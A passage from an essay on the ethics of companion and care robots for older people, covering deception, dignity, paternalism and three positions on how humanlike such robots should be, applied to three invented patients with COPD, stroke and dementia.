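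Human carers already face similar choices. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping, which reassured her that he would soon be back. They also cite Rebecca Dresser's ranking of approaches, from distraction and going along with a person's beliefs to outright lies, which she would allow only as a last resort to prevent harm. A robotic seal that purrs on someone's lap seems closer to distraction, but having a talking doll tell a woman that it is her grandson is lying to her.

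Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, sets out four conditions under which a robot may deceive a patient. Broadly, the deception must be in the patient's interests, increase her autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent. A care home could come close to meeting the transparency condition by explaining the robot seal to a resident and her family beforehand and answering honestly whenever she asks about it. The autonomy condition is harder to meet, because soothing someone doesn't obviously give her more control over her life, unless being calm lets her make choices she was too upset to make before.

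In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015), Coeckelbergh argues that most people already accept some deception for the good of young children and people with cognitive impairments, and points out that nobody objects to children's films with talking rabbits. But comparing adults with cognitive impairments to children is a problem. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that giving dolls and robot toys to people with dementia can infantilise them by suggesting that they are in a second childhood. They don't think this is inevitable, since some older people see a robot as a clever gadget and would be more embarrassed by an ordinary doll.

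Care staff tend to worry less about deception than philosophers do. Those interviewed for *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* often went along with residents who thought a robotic pet was alive, and paid more attention to how the pet affected residents than to whether they were deceived. Staff know the residents well, but they also benefit when residents are calm, so their judgement alone shouldn't settle the matter.

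People who might develop dementia are warier. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked 825 American adults how they would feel if they had dementia and their main carer let them believe that an artificial companion was human. Sixty-nine per cent said they would be uncomfortable, including 73 per cent of those aged 65 or over and 64 per cent of younger people.

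The respondents were overwhelmingly white and mostly well educated, and they were imagining a condition that most of them did not have. The question was also about a machine that passes for a person, so we can't tell from their answers what they would think of a robotic seal. But 31 per cent said they would be comfortable with a machine that passes for a person, too many to assume that everyone would refuse. It is sensible to ask people while they can still answer, and to record what they say.

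### Dignity and fewer visitors

Sparrow and Sparrow also argue that managers under financial pressure would use robots to replace staff, whatever the designers intended, because staff accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of running costs in the Australian care homes with the frailest residents. This argument would apply even if no robot deceived anyone. Even a robot that only cleaned floors could do harm, because for some residents the cleaner is one of the few people they talk to. When a cleaner moves a chair because a resident asks, the resident also has her wishes taken seriously by another person.

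Sharkey and Sharkey also worry about lost human contact, and add that families may use a robot to ease their guilt about leaving a parent alone. But they don't think human care always protects dignity. They retell the account of a woman whose husband had been asking for a urine bottle in hospital for an hour and a half. When she complained, a nurse said that staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair with no humanlike features would have spared him this by taking him to the toilet when he asked.

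Studies have not yet settled whether robots reduce human contact. Meanwhile, a care provider that wants to use one as a companion can lower that risk by promising not to cut staff hours or visits, and by publishing the figures for both.

### Is it paternalistic to say no?

Paternalism means overriding someone's wishes for their own good. Opponents of Sparrow and Sparrow can look paternalistic when they give robots to older people who never asked for them. Coeckelbergh argues that critics of these robots can be paternalistic too. If a woman enjoys her robot and a philosopher tells her that the relationship is an illusion and she should do without it, the philosopher is also overriding her judgement and needs a good reason.

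Coeckelbergh also questions whether we can separate what a robot really is from how it appears to the person using it. It may appear as a companion to a lonely user and as a machine to an engineer, and he sees no obvious reason to give either appearance priority. This is hard to accept in health care, where a man who thinks his robot will notice a heart attack needs to know if it can't. Coeckelbergh himself advises present-day designers to avoid robots that seem deceptive if they want people's trust.

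Sparrow and Sparrow answer the charge of paternalism by proposing that older people decide. They would gather a representative group and give its members time to question roboticists and critics before they vote. The choice should include realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer, rather than just a robot or nothing. Sparrow and Sparrow expect the group to reject most care robots.

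Such a vote would be a good way to decide how to spend public money on research, but not a good reason to take a doll away from someone who likes it. Even if 70 per cent of older people don't want a talking companion, the other 30 per cent may.

### Three positions

One position is to use the least humanlike design that achieves the health goal. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* proposes a similar rule of "minimally-necessary deception", and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that pretended care is problematic unless the gain is large enough. Doctors likewise avoid raising a drug's dose when a higher one would only add side effects. Extra warmth has known risks, including attachment and more errors in some language models, and no well-proven benefit for adherence. The rule also protects people who can't judge the risks for themselves. Its weakness is that patients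 may not use a device they find dull.

Another option is to match humanlikeness to the person's wishes. No single design would have suited both the New Zealand lung patient who befriended his robot and the one who felt policed. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) cites research in which older people wanted to turn off reminders, switch the machine off completely and control who received their data. Adults choose their own company without having to prove a health benefit. But people may choose a warm machine after ten minutes and regret it after a month, or grow more attached to it while enjoying it less.

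The third position treats companionship as a benefit in itself. The case for it is strongest when someone has no better company. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots in caring for older people* quotes Nancy Jecker, who argued that during a pandemic the alternative to a robot is often isolation, so the robot doesn't deprive anyone of human company. For a person near the end of life, an enjoyable afternoon matters even if it doesn't change any clinical score. But Sharkey and Sharkey point out that someone in solitary confinement would also benefit from a robot, and would benefit far more from friendly people. If a society accepts robots too readily, it may stop trying to provide human company.

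The following three invented patients show where these positions lead to different decisions.

### Ruth, who forgets her inhaler

Ruth is 72 and mentally sharp. She has COPD and often forgets her preventer inhaler. The least humanlike design is a sensor that buzzes when a dose is due, with a nurse who phones if she misses several. If Ruth would rather have a talking robot, respecting her wishes is a reason to let her have one, though a health service could reasonably decline to pay extra for it. Someone who values companionship would also ask whether she is lonely, because a buzzer can't help with loneliness. Her clinic should offer company separately, so she doesn't have to accept a robot friend to get a reminder.

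| Feature | Decision for Ruth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Buzzer first, speech if she prefers it | Evidence: in separate trials, buzzers with follow-up raised adherence about as much as a robot with follow-up |
| Name | Whatever she likes, or none | Values: it is her home |
| Role | A reminder, not a nurse | Values: honesty about what it can do |
| Relational talk | Off at first, easy to turn on | Evidence: no proven gain in adherence. Values: she may simply enjoy it |
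| Claims to feelings | Off unless she asks for them, and never about missed doses | Values: pretending is her choice, but guilt is a bad way to get someone to take medicine |

Ruth might enjoy hearing a robot say it missed her, even though she knows it didn't, and it is hard to justify forbidding that. But if the robot says "I was worried when you missed your pill", it is using a false feeling to pressure her.

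The patient can consent for herself once she knows who sees her inhaler data and when they will call. After three months, a nurse should go over the sensor's record with her and ask whether the reminders annoy her. If she chose a robot, she should be able to return it at any time and keep the buzzer. If the programme ends and she has grown fond of the robot, the clinic should explain which functions will stop and then let her keep it.

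### Daniel, who exercises alone after a stroke

Daniel is 66 and has a weak right arm. His physiotherapist has given him daily exercises, but he finds them boring and nobody is there to correct him. Even the least humanlike design needs some social features to help him. He has to watch his arm, so spoken corrections are more useful than text, and a demonstration helps if he forgets a movement.

The three positions differ mainly over conversation. The least humanlike coach would correct Daniel and count his repetitions. Under the second position, he would choose between a chatty and a strict coach, and could switch each day. One woman in the Carnegie Mellon pilot wanted to switch when she was tired. Someone who values companionship would add a conversation after the exercises, when it can't distract Daniel, and would also look for a local stroke group for him.

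| Feature | Decision for Daniel | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Clear, short spoken corrections | Evidence: continuous feedback improved older adults' exercise, though not in stroke patients |
| Name | Optional | Values: his preference |
| Role | Exercise coach, not physiotherapist | Values: honesty, which California law also requires on this point |
| Relational talk | Praise for movements it has actually measured, small talk only if he wants it | Evidence: people enjoy friendly talk, but nobody has shown that it makes them exercise more. Values: empty praise is disrespectful |
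| Claims to feelings | None | Values: "You reached higher than yesterday" is true and encouraging, while "I'm proud of you" is not true |

A physical robot may be worth borrowing for a few weeks, because people have done exercises more accurately with a robot than with a screen. If Daniel does just as well when he switches to a tablet, he doesn't need the robot.

*Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations Regarding the Use of Robotic Coaching Solutions for Older Adults* warns that users may wrongly think a machine's messages come from a clinician, or not realise that a human is sometimes guiding the machine. Daniel therefore needs to know whether his physiotherapist watches the sessions live, reads a weekly summary or sees nothing. If the stroke has affected his speech or understanding, staff should explain this with pictures and ask him to show what he would do if he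 felt dizzy.

The physiotherapist should test Daniel's arm after six weeks, since a long record of cheerful sessions could hide a lack of progress. Daniel should know the end date from the start. In the last fortnight, the coach could lead every other session, and Daniel could do the rest from a printed plan or with the stroke group.

### Elsie, who is distressed in the afternoons

Elsie is 84 and has moderate dementia. Most afternoons she cries and looks for her husband, who died years ago. Before anyone brings her a robot, staff should check whether she is in pain, hungry, too hot or frightened by noise, and whether somebody could sit with her. Calming her with a robot while her pain goes untreated would be bad care under all three positions.

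If she still needs comfort, the least humanlike option is a soft toy or a robotic seal left switched off. Her wishes are hard to follow because she may once have said she would hate to be fooled, but now reach for the seal whenever she sees it. Philosophers disagree about whether the earlier or the present wish should count for more, and no trial can settle that. Someone who values companionship would switch the seal on and count her enjoyment as a benefit, as long as people still visited her.

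| Feature | Decision for Elsie | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Animal sounds at most, no speech | Values: a talking machine could tell her things that are false and that she can't check |
| Name | Any name she gives it | Values: going along with her is kinder than correcting her |
| Role | An animal, never her husband or a grandchild | Values: posing as family exploits what she can't remember |
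| Relational talk | From staff, not the machine | Values: she needs people who know her |
| Claims to feelings | None in words | Evidence: the moving seal got more attention than the switched-off one, but no clear improvement in mood. Values: whether that attention justifies the illusion |

Staff should start with the soft toy, and try the moving seal if the toy doesn't interest Elsie. If she asks whether the seal is alive, they can say, "It's a robot. Would you like to hold him?" They needn't interrupt to correct her if she talks to it happily. An earlier written refusal should rule out anything that imitates a person. With the seal, her present pleasure seems more important than a general dislike of being fooled, but that is a value judgement and her family may reasonably disagree.

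She probably can't give full consent, so whoever has legal authority to decide for her should do so after hearing from people who know her. She can still refuse, and the session should end if she pushes the seal away or looks frightened. After two weeks, and then monthly, staff should compare how often she is distressed with and without it, and check that she isn't getting fewer visits.

Losing the seal can upset people, so staff should wait until Elsie loses interest before they put it back, or offer her tea and company first. The home should own the seal and keep a similar one in case it breaks. If she stops responding to it, they can leave it on a shelf where she can ask for it.
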